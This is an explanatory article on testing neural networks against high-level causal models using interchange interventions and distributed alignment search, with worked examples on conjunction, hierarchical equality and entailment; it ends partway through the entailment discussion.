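# Testing neural networks against models with several intermediate variables: hierarchical equality, price brackets and arithmetic

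## What does it mean for a network to match a model with several intermediate variables?

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training instead of from written instructions. It passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, called its activity, which the network computes from the numbers in the previous layer. Anyone with access to the network can read these numbers, but they are unlabelled, so reading them rarely explains how the network arrives at its answers. Correct answers don't reveal the method either. Two networks can both add three numbers perfectly even if one adds the first two and then the third, and the other uses a method no person would write down.

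Causal abstraction is a framework for testing claims about how a network does a task. A researcher writes down a small algorithm for the task, changes the result of one of its steps, makes what should be the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether the two still give the same answer. The simplest tests involve a single step, but many tasks have more than one. Deciding whether a price falls within a bracket requires comparing it with both a lower and an upper limit, and adding two-digit numbers on paper takes a sum and a carry. Researchers have tested algorithms with several such steps against small networks that compare pairs of objects, and against language models that check prices or add numbers.

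### Swapping a value between two inputs

The high-level model is an algorithm that the researcher writes down, with a few variables and a rule for computing each one. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of adding three digits, x + y + z. Its high-level model computes S = x + y, copies z into a variable w, and outputs S + w. The variables S and w are called intermediate because the model computes them between input and output.

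To test whether a network also computes x + y along the way, the researcher needs two inputs. The model and the network run on the base input, while the source input only supplies a value. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), so that S = 4 + 5 = 9 on the source. Running the model on the base while forcing S to be 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. This operation is called an interchange intervention, or swap. Its result is a counterfactual output, which is what the model would output if S had the source's value and everything else were unchanged. The prediction is sharp because 12 differs from the correct sums for both inputs, 6 and 15.

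The researcher then performs the same operation on the network. They run the network on the source and record the activity at some location. Then they run it on the base, overwrite that location with the recorded activity, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the location holds x + y and the later layers use it as the model uses S, the network should answer 12.

The choice of which location to overwrite is itself a hypothesis. An alignment assigns each variable of the high-level model to a part of the network's activity. The assignment is obvious for inputs and outputs. For example, if a network answers yes or no, a positive output number counts as yes. For intermediate variables, the researcher has to find the location. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) explains that the pattern at that location on a given input stands for the value the high-level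 variable has on the same input. If two inputs produce the same pattern but the variable differs between them, the alignment fails before the researcher swaps any activity.

An easier way to look for a variable is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read it off the activity. But a probe only detects that the information is present. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues used both probes and swaps on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With probes, they found the relation between the two object phrases in nearly every location they examined, but with swaps, they found only a few locations where that information had the expected effect on the answer.

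### Scoring the match

In the ideal case the network and the high-level model agree after every possible swap. Geiger and colleagues call the high-level model a constructive abstraction of the network when this holds for all interventions on the aligned parts. Trained networks seldom manage it, so researchers report a share instead, the interchange intervention accuracy or IIA:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{\mathrm{swap}}(b,s)=H_{\mathrm{swap}}(b,s)\big]$$

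Here D is the set of test pairs, b is a base and s is a source. N-swap is the network's answer on b after the aligned activity is set to its value on s, and H-swap is the high-level model's answer on b after the corresponding variable is set to its value on s. The bracket is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. When a trial swaps several variables, each base comes with several sources, and the sum runs over these combinations of a base and its sources.

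If every source is identical to its base, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. A network can therefore have perfect accuracy but a poor IIA when the sources differ from their bases. The high-level model always gives the correct answer, so a network that gets the base wrong before any swap will disagree with it for reasons unrelated to the alignment. The interpretability benchmark *MIB* (2025) drops any trial in which the network answers the base or the source incorrectly.

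Testing every combination of inputs is feasible only for toy tasks. For other tasks, D is a sample, and a high score supports the alignment on the sampled pairs. It does not prove exact abstraction, as Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) point out in *PLOT*.

### A network that fails the test and then passes it

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a good small example. The task is logical conjunction, where the correct answer is True only if both inputs are true. The high-level model copies the first input into a variable V₁ and the second into V₂, then outputs their conjunction.

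The network has two hidden units, H₁ and H₂. It encodes True as 1 and False as 0, treats the two inputs as a point in the plane, and rotates that point by 20 degrees:

$$H_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad H_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The output is O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8, and the network answers True when O is positive. It gets all four inputs right:

| Input | H₁ | H₂ | O | Answer |
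|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The natural first guess is to align V₁ with H₁ and V₂ with H₂. With [0, 1] as the base and [1, 1] as the source, swapping V₁ makes it True in the high-level model. V₂ is already True, so the output is True. In the network, the same swap gives H₁ its source value of 0.60, while H₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which counts as False.

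This follows from the weights. The first input contributes 0.94 to H₁ and 0.34 to H₂, so swapping H₁ transfers only the 0.94. Without the other 0.34, the output stays below zero.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the network does not hold the two inputs separately. They sit in two separate directions of the plane, and those directions happen not to line up with the units. Rotating the hidden activity back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates Y₁ and Y₂:

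$$Y_1 = H_1\cos 20^\circ + H_2\sin 20^\circ = x_1,\qquad Y_2 = -H_1\sin 20^\circ + H_2\cos 20^\circ = x_2$$

We can now repeat the swap on Y₁. The base [0, 1] has coordinates (0, 1), and replacing the first coordinate with the source's value gives (1, 1). Converting these coordinates back to hidden units gives H₁ = 0.60 and H₂ = 1.28. The network's output is then 0.08, which means True, the same result as the model's. With this alignment, the network and the model give the same result for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%.

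The example shows that a swap can fail because of the coordinates used. It doesn't show whether networks compute interesting quantities, since Y₁ and Y₂ are just the inputs. A subspace is a set of directions in a layer's activity. It may run across many units, each of which may also take part in other subspaces. A researcher who swaps only whole units will miss variables that the network stores this way.

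### How distributed alignment search finds the directions

The right rotation for the conjunction network follows from its weights, but nobody knows it in advance for a layer with hundreds of units. Earlier searches tested groups of whole units and kept the group with the highest IIA. They usually tested only a short list of candidates, because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units out of 32. A search over whole units could not have found Y₁, since no group of whole units equals it.

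Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 paper, learns the rotation by gradient descent, the process of repeated adjustment that also trains networks. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. Training then repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a base input and one source input for each variable that the trial will swap. Run the network on all of them and record the layer's activity each time.
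2. Multiply each recorded activity by the current rotation matrix R. The rotated coordinates fall into blocks: one block for each high-level variable, and a remainder that belongs to none of them.
3. In the base's rotated activity, replace the block for each swapped variable with the same block from that variable's source. Leave everything else as it was.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the layer, and let the rest of the network compute an answer.
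5. Perform the corresponding swap in the high-level model and read off its counterfactual output.
6. Measure how far the network's answer is from that output, and adjust R slightly so as to reduce the gap. The network's own weights stay as they are.

Write h(b) for the layer's activity on the base and h(sⱼ) for its activity on the source for variable j. Let Pⱼ be the operation that keeps block j and sets all other coordinates to zero, with P₀ keeping whatever the trial leaves alone. Steps 2 to 4 then amount to

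$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\Big(P_0\,R\,h(b)+\sum_{j=1}^{k}P_j\,R\,h(s_j)\Big)$$

and the quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L}(R)=\sum_{b,s_1,\dots,s_k}\mathrm{CE}\Big(N\big(b;\,h\leftarrow h^{*}\big),\;H\big(b;\,X_1\leftarrow X_1(s_1),\dots,X_k\leftarrow X_k(s_k)\big)\Big)$$

where X₁ to Xₖ are the high-level variables and CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network puts less probability on the high-level model's answer. The high-level model therefore serves as the teacher. It supplies the label for each trial, and often that label is the wrong answer to the base input.

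Restricting R to rotations (strictly, orthogonal matrices, which also allow reflections) matters for two reasons. A rotation loses no information, so a swap that replaces nothing leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The blocks are also at right angles to one another, so overwriting one doesn't change the coordinates in the others. *Finding Alignments* notes that other invertible functions could in principle be used. Any function applied before the swap is called an alignment map, and later work has tried non-linear ones. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the block sizes along with the rotation, so researchers don't have to guess them.

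A rotation of 512 units is a matrix with about 260,000 entries, so it could memorise the pairs it was trained on. The final score should therefore come from pairs not used in training, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. Even on new pairs, though, a rotation can reliably change the network's answer through a mechanism the network itself never uses. For this reason, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that agreement under swaps is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the network, even when the alignment map is linear.

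### What a joint test adds

Suppose the high-level model has two intermediate variables. One option is to test them separately, by learning and scoring a rotation for the first variable and then doing the same with a new rotation for the second. Because the tests are independent, the directions found for the first variable may overlap with those found for the second, or the two variables may be found in different layers.

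A joint test uses one rotation of one layer and gives each variable its own block. The blocks cannot overlap, and both have to work under the same rotation. This tests the stronger claim that, at one point in its computation, the network holds both quantities in a form that allows either to change without disturbing the other. A low joint score is ambiguous, because a network that computes one quantity early and the other late might use both and still fail at every layer.

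Trials can also differ in how many variables they swap. Some swap one and leave the other at its base value, while others swap both, each from a different source. In the three-digit sum, we can add a second source, (7, 8, 9), to the earlier pair. Taking S from (4, 5, 6) and w from (7, 8, 9) gives a prediction of 9 + 9 = 18, which doesn't depend on any of the base's digits. But the rest of the network's layer still has its values from the base. If those values affect the network's answer, a double swap can reveal it even when single swaps do not.

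A small constructed example shows that the difference is real. The task is conjunction, as before, and the network has a layer of three units. The first unit holds input p, the second holds input q, and the third holds r, which is on when at least one of the inputs is true. The later part of the network answers True only if all three units are on. This network solves the task because r is always on when p and q both are. We align V₁ with the first unit and V₂ with the second.

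When only one variable is swapped, the network always agrees with the high-level model. They could disagree only if r were off when the model outputs True, and r is off only when both base inputs are false. Swapping one variable then leaves the other false, so the model also outputs False. But when both variables are swapped into the base [0, 0] and each source supplies a true value, the model outputs True, while r stays off and the network outputs False. This happens in 4 of the 64 possible combinations of a base and two sources. The alignment scores 100% when the variables are swapped one at a time and 94% when they are swapped together, because the network relies on r, a third quantity that the high-level model does not contain.

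The DAS paper mixes both sorts of trial. When a high-level model has two intermediate variables, each training example randomly swaps either one of them, using a single source, or both, using two sources. The more recent *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also uses multiple sources, building each counterfactual by giving every intermediate variable a value from its own source input.

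*Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a tutorial by Geiger, runs the joint test on a network with hand-set weights, so the correct alignment is known. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct output is true when the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Four hidden units compute the differences between the objects in the first pair, so they are all zero exactly when those objects are equal. Four more do the same for the second pair. The network matched the high-level model in all 2,048 trials, which swapped the first group of units, the second group or both. Because the test needed no search or rotation, it is a useful check that the scoring gives a perfect score to a network that computes the two quantities in separate places.

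Double swaps involve many more combinations than single swaps. With three possible shapes for each object there are 81 inputs, which make 6,561 base–source pairs for a single swap and 531,441 triples for a double one. Geiger and colleagues checked a hand-built network for this task exhaustively in their 2025 paper. With realistic inputs, experimenters have to sample, so the score depends partly on which trials they draw.

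### Why a raw score needs something beside it

An alignment can have a high IIA and still be wrong about where the network stores its variables. In the two-unit conjunction network, aligning V₁ with H₁ failed, but with the published weights, the network and the model give different outputs for only one of the 16 combinations of base and source, the pair worked out above. The failed alignment therefore has an IIA of 15 in 16, or 94%.

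Swapping an irrelevant part of the network would produce most of that score, because in many trials the high-level model predicts that the swap will not change the answer. In an addition example from *MIB*, the base is 17 + 25, the source is 30 + 47, and the swapped variable is the carry from the units column. The base has a carry and the source has none, so the model's answer drops from 42 to 32. If the source were 38 + 47, which also has a carry, the predicted answer would stay at 42, and swapping an irrelevant part of the network would count as a success.

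The change-nothing score measures this. It is the IIA of a swap that has no effect, which equals the share of trials in which the high-level model's counterfactual output is the same as its ordinary output on the base. For V₁ in the conjunction task, the score is 12 out of 16.

A swap can also transfer the network's final answer rather than an intermediate variable. Near the end of a network, the activity may contain little besides that answer. Swapping it makes the network give the source's answer, which will often match the model's prediction even though the site holds no intermediate variable. The answer-only score is the IIA that a site would reach if it carried only the network's final answer. With one source per trial, it is the share of trials in which the model's counterfactual output equals its ordinary output on the source. In a joint test, the score also depends on which block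 is assumed to hold the answer. Trials that swap this block return the answer of that block's source, and all other trials return the base's answer. For V₁ in the conjunction task, the answer-only score is again 12 in 16.

| What the swap does | Agreement with the model | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Has no effect | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Brings over the source's final answer | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Replaces H₁ | 15 of 16 | 94% |
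| Replaces Y₁ | 16 of 16 | 100% |

To separate a real match from both of these, a test needs pairs where the model's prediction differs from both the base's answer and the source's answer. When the output is yes or no, the base and source must share an answer and the model must predict the opposite. Conjunction has only one such pair, with [0, 1] as the base and [1, 0] as the source. Both are False, and swapping V₁ should produce True. The faulty alignment passes even this test by luck, so one such pair is clearly too few. The H₁ value taken from the source lacks the 0.34 that a true second input would have subtracted, which exactly offsets the 0.34 missing from H₂.

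Experimenters can lower the change-nothing score by choosing pairs in which the swap should change the output. Geiger and colleagues singled out these "impactful" pairs in the 2021 paper. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses only such pairs, which brings the score to zero. Careless sampling raises the score, and *MIB* warns that naive ways of drawing inputs can leave out the crucial cases.

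The answer-only score is hard to eliminate. One experimental approach is to swap the layer's entire activity, which passes on everything the source run had computed at that point. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared this full swap with DAS, which swaps only a few learned directions, on tasks where the expected output is the source's own answer. On these tasks, the accuracy of the full swap is the network's ordinary accuracy on the sources. Yet among 1,103 cases in which the effect of a DAS swap exceeded the paper's reference level, DAS was significantly more accurate than the full swap in 555 and significantly less accurate in 13. A learned swap can evidently affect the output more strongly than the network's own activity does, though accuracy doesn't show this when both methods reach 100%.

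Restricting the conjunction test to impactful pairs leaves four trials. The alignment with H₁ gets three of them right, the same number that a site carrying only the final answer would get.

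## Does a network trained on hierarchical equality compute the two equalities?

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the correct output is the truth value of (w = x) = (y = z). It is True when both pairs match or neither does, so AABB and ABCD are True, while AABC and ABCC are False. A person would probably compare the first two objects, compare the last two, and then check whether the two results agree. As a high-level model, this method has two intermediate variables, the left equality and the right equality.

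The task comes from research on animal minds. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, trace it to the psychologist David Premack, who suggested in 1983 that judging relations between relations might be a kind of symbolic thought that only language makes possible. In 1997 Thompson, Oden and Boysen found that chimpanzees could do the task if they had first learned to judge single pairs as same or different, but failed without that training.

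The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued that standard neural networks, which have no built-in symbols, could not learn even simple equality in a way that extends to new objects. Geiger and colleagues traced the failures to generalize to how experimenters had coded the inputs. If each object has its own input position, training never changes the weights attached to a new object's position, so the network's response to that object is arbitrary. If each object is instead represented by a random list of numbers, every position is in use from the start. With this coding, a network with two hidden layers learned hierarchical equality and applied it correctly to new objects. It needed more than 20,000 examples, while a network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000.

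They suspected that the extra layer helped by letting the network compute the two equalities before comparing them. In a further experiment, they built this method into a model by using one small equality network three times. The model beat chance on the hierarchical task without being trained on it, and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. But an ordinary network need not work this way, and how fast it learns is weak evidence about its method.

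Geiger and colleagues tested the suspicion in the 2023 paper that introduced DAS. Their network has three hidden layers of 16 or 32 units. Each unit is a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network scored 100% on inputs it had not seen.

### A network with the method built in

The hand-built network in Geiger's tutorial, which passed all 2,048 swap trials, is a useful comparison because its method is known. Each object is a pair of numbers, and there are two hidden layers of eight units. In the first layer, four units compute the positive and negative parts of w − x, coordinate by coordinate, and the other four do the same for y − z. Adding up each group gives the total difference within each pair:

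$$D_L=|w_1-x_1|+|w_2-x_2|,\qquad D_R=|y_1-z_1|+|y_2-z_2|$$

The second layer has one unit for each of these totals, and two more that compute the positive parts of D_L − D_R and D_R − D_L. The other four stay at zero. The output layer then computes

$$s=|D_L-D_R|-0.999999\,(D_L+D_R)$$

and the network answers False if s is above a threshold of 10⁻¹⁴, and True otherwise. If both pairs match, both totals are zero, so s is zero and the answer is True. If only one pair matches, s is a millionth of the other pair's difference, which is tiny but above the threshold, so the answer is False. If neither matches, the subtracted sum outweighs the first term and the answer is True. (The last case would go wrong only if one difference were about two million times the other.)

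This example swaps the left equality. The base has w = x = (0.2, 0.5), y = (0.9, 0.1) and z = (0.4, 0.6), so D_L = 0 and D_R = 1.0. Only the left pair matches, so the answer is False. The source has w = (0.7, 0.3) and x = (0.1, 0.8), followed by two identical objects, so D_L = 1.1, D_R = 0 and the answer is also False. In the high-level model, replacing the base's left equality with the source's makes both pairs unequal, so the predicted answer is True. In the network, overwriting the four left-hand units with their source values gives D_L = 1.1 and D_R = 1.0, so s is about −2.0 and the answer is True.

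The first layer represents the left equality in the pattern across all four units, not as a yes or no in any single unit. The swap works because the later layers depend on that pattern in the right way. A trained network may well spread its variables across units too, but the experimenter doesn't know in advance which directions to look at.

### What a useless swap would score

In the conjunction example, a swap with no effect scored 75%. Hierarchical equality is a much stricter test, because changing either equality always changes the answer. L and R stand for the left and right equalities, b for the base input and s for the source input. When a trial swaps both variables, the two sources are s₁ and s₂. We assume that the inputs are independent and that each equality is true half the time.

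| Variable swapped | Model answers True if | A swap with no effect is right if | A left block holding only the final answer is right if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | L(s) = R(b) | L(s) = L(b) | R(s) = R(b) |
| Right | L(b) = R(s) | R(s) = R(b) | R(s) = R(b) |
| Both | L(s₁) = R(s₂) | the base's answer happens to match | R(s₁) = R(s₂) |

In the top row, the model's answer after the swap differs from its ordinary answer on the base exactly when the source's left equality differs from the base's, which happens half the time. If the left block holds only the final answer, the network returns the source's answer, which compares L(s) with R(s), while the model compares L(s) with R(b). The two answers agree only if the two right equalities are the same, which also happens half the time. Every condition in the last two columns has a probability of one half, so the change-nothing and answer-only scores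 are both 0.50, whatever the mix of trials and whichever block holds the answer.

A layer could also do better than that by holding only one of the two variables in usable form. Suppose the left block works perfectly and the right block has no effect. Trials that swap only the left equality would all succeed, and the rest would succeed half the time. If the three kinds of trial are equally common, the total is 0.67. A joint score in the 0.60s may therefore mean that only one of the variables is usable.

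These figures depend on how the experimenters sample inputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with each equality true in half of the inputs. The DAS paper reports only that its datasets were balanced across the two output labels. Such a dataset can still contain more matching pairs on one side than the other, which could change the reference scores somewhat.

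### The scores by layer

Geiger and colleagues compared three high-level models. One computes both equalities and then compares them. Another computes only the left equality and does everything else in a single final step. The last copies the first object, w, into a variable and does all the computation in the final step. All three solve the task perfectly, so the network's accuracy is not evidence for one over another. Each cell in the table gives three IIAs, for both equalities, for the left equality only and for the identity of the first object, in that order.

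| Units per layer | Dimensions per variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 / 0.85 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 / 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 / 0.90 / 0.52 | 0.57 / 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.52 | 0.63 / 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 / 0.94 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
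| 32 | 16 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.49 | 0.67 / 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
| Search over groups of units | – | 0.60 / 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.57 / 0.54 |
| Nearest unit-aligned version | – | 0.73 / 0.60 / 0.46 | 0.56 / 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.49 / 0.48 |

In the joint test at layer 1, with 16 units and eight dimensions for each equality, the network's output matches the high-level model's in essentially every trial, whereas useless swaps would score 0.50. With only one dimension per equality, the score is still 0.88. This is good evidence that the network first compares the objects within each pair, and that its later layers use the two results as the high-level model does.

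The model that copies the first object stays near 0.50 throughout, so DAS doesn't produce a high score for every model that solves the task. (In small untrained networks, DAS could not raise the score for the equality model either.) The result also suggests that by layer 1 the network no longer holds w in a form that can change separately from x, but it would take a further test to show whether the matched subspace is free of the objects' identities.

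The model with both equalities contains the left-equality model. If a rotation handles every trial of the joint test, its left block also handles every trial that swaps only the left equality. So when the joint model scores 1.00, the left-equality model should too. In the table it scores only 0.90 with the same network size and the same eight dimensions, probably because the search missed a better rotation. Similarly, at layer 3, DAS reached only 0.50 for the left equality while the search over groups of units reached 0.57, even though a rotation can reproduce any grouping of units. A DAS score is a lower bound on what the best rotation could achieve, so a low score doesn't rule out a better rotation.

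The last two rows of the table are the paper's case for rotating. On the joint test at layer 1, the best group of whole units scored 0.60. But the search tried only "sliding windows" of neighbouring units. The order of units in a trained network is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the units that carry one variable to be neighbours.

The other comparison starts from the learned rotation and finds a nearby alignment that uses whole units. The procedure finds the largest entry of the rotation matrix, ignoring sign, pairs the corresponding unit and rotated direction, removes that entry's row and column, and repeats. This alignment scored 0.73, so the sliding-window search had missed better whole-unit alignments, and the gap between 0.60 and 1.00 overstates what the rotation contributes. The gap between 0.73 and 1.00 is a better estimate, though a wider search over units might narrow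 it. Sutter and colleagues built their groups by repeatedly adding the unit that reduced the error most, and whole units still generally did worst.

### Why the match disappears after layer 1

The network must merge the two equalities somewhere, because its output is a single yes or no. But even if it computes both equalities by layer 1, the layer 3 scores are poor evidence that it has merged them by layer 3, because the test could not have succeeded at that layer in any network.

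Layer 3 is the last hidden layer. The network's decision depends on how far True is ahead of False, and this lead is a weighted sum of the layer's activity plus a constant. Rotating the activity, swapping a block and rotating back replaces one part of the sum and leaves the rest alone. After a swap of the left equality, the lead is therefore p + q, where p depends only on the source and q only on the base. Take one source whose left pair is equal and one whose left pair is unequal, with contributions p_E and p_U. Take also one base whose right pair is equal and one whose right pair is unequal, with contributions q_E and q_U. To match the high-level model in all four combinations, the network needs

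$$p_E+q_E>0,\qquad p_U+q_U>0,\qquad p_E+q_U\le 0,\qquad p_U+q_E\le 0$$

The first two conditions add up to a positive total, and the last two add up to a total that is zero or negative. But both totals are p_E + p_U + q_E + q_U, so the four conditions cannot all hold, and at most three of the four combinations can be correct. The same argument applies to swapping the right equality or both equalities. With balanced inputs, no rotation of the last hidden layer can score above 0.75.

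In the hand-built network, two units in the second and last hidden layer are D_L and D_R, so anyone can read both equalities off that layer. The ceiling of 0.75 still applies there, because the network has already computed the values it uses from the equalities. If both pairs in the base match and the D_L unit takes the value 1.1 from a source, the high-level model predicts False. But the units for the positive parts of D_L − D_R and D_R − D_L keep their base values of zero, so s is about −1.1 and the network answers True.

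That ceiling does not apply at layer 2 of the trained network, because one more ReLU layer follows before the output. One ReLU layer and a weighted sum are enough to compare two equalities, as the hand-built network does with D_L and D_R. The trained network could therefore have kept the equalities separate up to layer 2, but the joint scores there are only 0.51 to 0.57 with 16 units and 0.63 to 0.67 with 32.

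The network may start comparing the two equalities as soon as it has computed them, since it has three hidden layers and needs only two for the task. That would explain these numbers. But both variables might still be present at layer 2 in a form that no rotation can separate, or the search may again have failed to find the best rotation. In the wider network, 0.67 happens to be the score a layer would get if only one of the equalities were usable. That would have to be the right-hand equality, because the left-hand one scored just 0.65 by itself, but the paper reports no test of the right-hand equality alone.

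Sutter and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a trained network of the same design. They ran it on 1,280,000 inputs and measured the smallest distances between the activity patterns at each layer. The figures below are averages over ten random seeds.

| Smallest distance between two inputs with | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two equalities | 0.00057 | 0.00045 | 0.00033 |
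| Different equalities | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Different answers | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.089 |

Inputs with different answers always have different equalities, so the middle row can be smaller than the bottom row only because of pairs that share an answer, such as AABB and ABCD. If layer 3 held only the answer, these pairs would be about as close together as inputs with the same equalities. They are about 45 times further apart, so some trace of the separate equalities remains. But the distance between inputs with different answers grows from about twice the distance between inputs with different equalities at layer 1 to six times at layer 3, as expected if the answer increasingly dominates.

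These distances vary a good deal between seeds, and the smallest distances depend on a few extreme pairs. Like probes, they may also detect traces that have no effect on the output. A reasonable reading is that the merging is gradual, and that by layer 3 the equalities are still detectable but the network mostly no longer uses them.

The drop may also occur at different layers in different trained networks. With rotations, Sutter and colleagues report a substantial drop in the third layer, where the arithmetic guarantees one. In the original experiment, most of the drop had already happened at layer 2. When Sutter and colleagues used non-linear alignment maps, the drop disappeared, which is possible because the ceiling of 0.75 holds only for linear maps.

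### Which trials and data lie behind the scores

The trials described in the DAS paper's appendix are the random mix of single and double swaps described earlier. This supports the claim that the network holds both equalities at once more strongly than single swaps alone would. The appendix doesn't give the proportions or separate scores for the different kinds of trial. Sutter and colleagues swapped the left equality in a third of trials, the right in a third, and both in a third.

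However, the double swaps add less to the headline score than they seem to, because each is equivalent to a single swap. With 16 units and eight dimensions per equality, the two blocks fill the layer, so swapping both replaces everything from the base. The layer then holds the left block from the first source and the right block from the second. Taking the second source as the base and swapping in only the left block from the first produces exactly the same state. The same is true with 32 units and 16 dimensions per equality, and in the hand-built network, whose two groups of four units make up its whole first layer.

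Double swaps become a separate check when the blocks are smaller. With two dimensions per equality in the 16-unit network, twelve dimensions keep their base values while both variables change, so any influence of those twelve on the answer can cause errors. The joint score is 0.97. If a third of the trials were double swaps, at least 91% of them succeeded, even if every error was in a double swap. In some ways this is stronger evidence than the 1.00, because the condition is harder and the network nearly meets it.

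The scores in the table are the best of three runs of the search, measured on the same trials used to train the rotation. The rotation had very little room to memorise those trials, because a rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 independent angles and the search fitted them to 640,000 trials. Memorisation would be a serious worry with a large rotation. Picking the best of three runs is defensible when the question is whether a good rotation exists, although it hides how often the search fails. A more important limit is that all three runs used the same trained network, so the results show how reliably DAS finds the equalities in that network, but not how often training produces a network that has them.

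Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and scored their alignments on 10,000 trials kept out of training. They describe their results with rotations as consistent with the original pattern. In his tutorial, Geiger also trains a new network, with three layers of 16 units, on about a million examples. It reached 99.6% accuracy on its training examples and did about as well on 10,000 examples made from new objects. Geiger and colleagues write in *Causal Abstraction* that the tutorial reproduces the DAS result.

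In the tutorial, each object in the trained network's data is four random numbers between −1 and 1, rounded to two decimal places. Two objects drawn this way fall within 0.1 of each other in all four numbers only about once in 11,000 pairs. A network could therefore score almost perfectly by checking whether two objects are close, even if it couldn't distinguish nearly equal objects from equal ones. The swap trials use objects of the same kind, so they would give the same IIA whether the network computes "equal" or "nearly equal". Testing which one it computes would require unequal pairs that differ only slightly.

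## Is the matched variable the relation itself, or a record of the inputs?

In the hierarchical equality task, replacing the left block of layer 1 has the effect that the high-level model predicts for a change in the left equality. This doesn't show whether the block holds the result of the comparison ("equal" or "unequal") or the two objects themselves, which the network would compare later.

These swaps can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose the base is AABB and the source is CDEE. If the block stores whether the first two objects are equal, the swap changes "equal" to "unequal" and the answer changes from True to False. If the block stores the objects themselves, the swap replaces A and A with C and D, the later layers compare those, and the answer again changes to False. The problem is clearest at the network's input, where replacing the base's first two objects with the source's gives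 CDBB, an ordinary input that an accurate network answers correctly. The model with both equalities would therefore score about 100% there, before the network has computed anything.

The block could also hold something between the relation and a record of the inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a smaller version of the hand-built network, in which each object is a single number and two units hold the positive parts of w − x and x − w. Together, these units encode the difference between the objects. The pairs (0.9, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.1) both give 0.5 and 0, so nobody could recover w from the units. But the units hold more than whether the objects are equal, because (0.9, 0.8), which is also an unequal pair, gives 0.1 and 0.

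### Searching for one object inside the subspace

In the DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues tried to answer this question with a decomposition test. If the left block stores the two objects w and x, some part of it should carry w alone, and replacing that part should change w but not x. The test looks for such a part in five steps.

1. Learn a rotation for the left equality in the usual way, then freeze it.
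2. Apply a second, smaller rotation to the coordinates of the left block only.
3. Replace half of the resulting coordinates with their values on the source. Leave the other half, and the rest of the layer, as they were on the base.
4. Undo both rotations and let the network finish.
5. Adjust the second rotation so that the answers agree with the high-level model that copies the first object into a variable.

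Write u(b) and u(s) for the block's coordinates on the base and the source, Q for the second rotation, and P for the operation that keeps the half to be replaced. The block's new coordinates are

$$u^{*}=Q^{-1}\big((I-P)\,Q\,u(b)+P\,Q\,u(s)\big)$$

and the target answer is the truth value of (w from the source = x from the base) = (y = z). With AABB as the base and ADEE as the source, bringing over the first object replaces A with A, so the answer should stay True. Bringing over the source's verdict, "unequal", would make it False.

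The test scored 0.50 or 0.51 at layer 1 in all six combinations of network and block size, although the frozen blocks scored 0.85 to 0.99 for the left equality. In one of the six, the block has a single dimension, and half of one rounds up to one, so nothing was left to decompose. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the networks were "truly learning to encode an abstract equality relation" and not just storing the objects.

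### A language model that judges entailment

They reached the opposite conclusion on a second task with two intermediate variables. Each example is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, and the network judges whether the first sentence makes the second true. "The people are playing sitars" entails "The people are playing instruments", because a sitar is an instrument. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing instruments" entails "The people are not playing sitars". About half of the examples are negated this way. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences are negated. It outputs the relation between the words, reversed if the sentences are negated.

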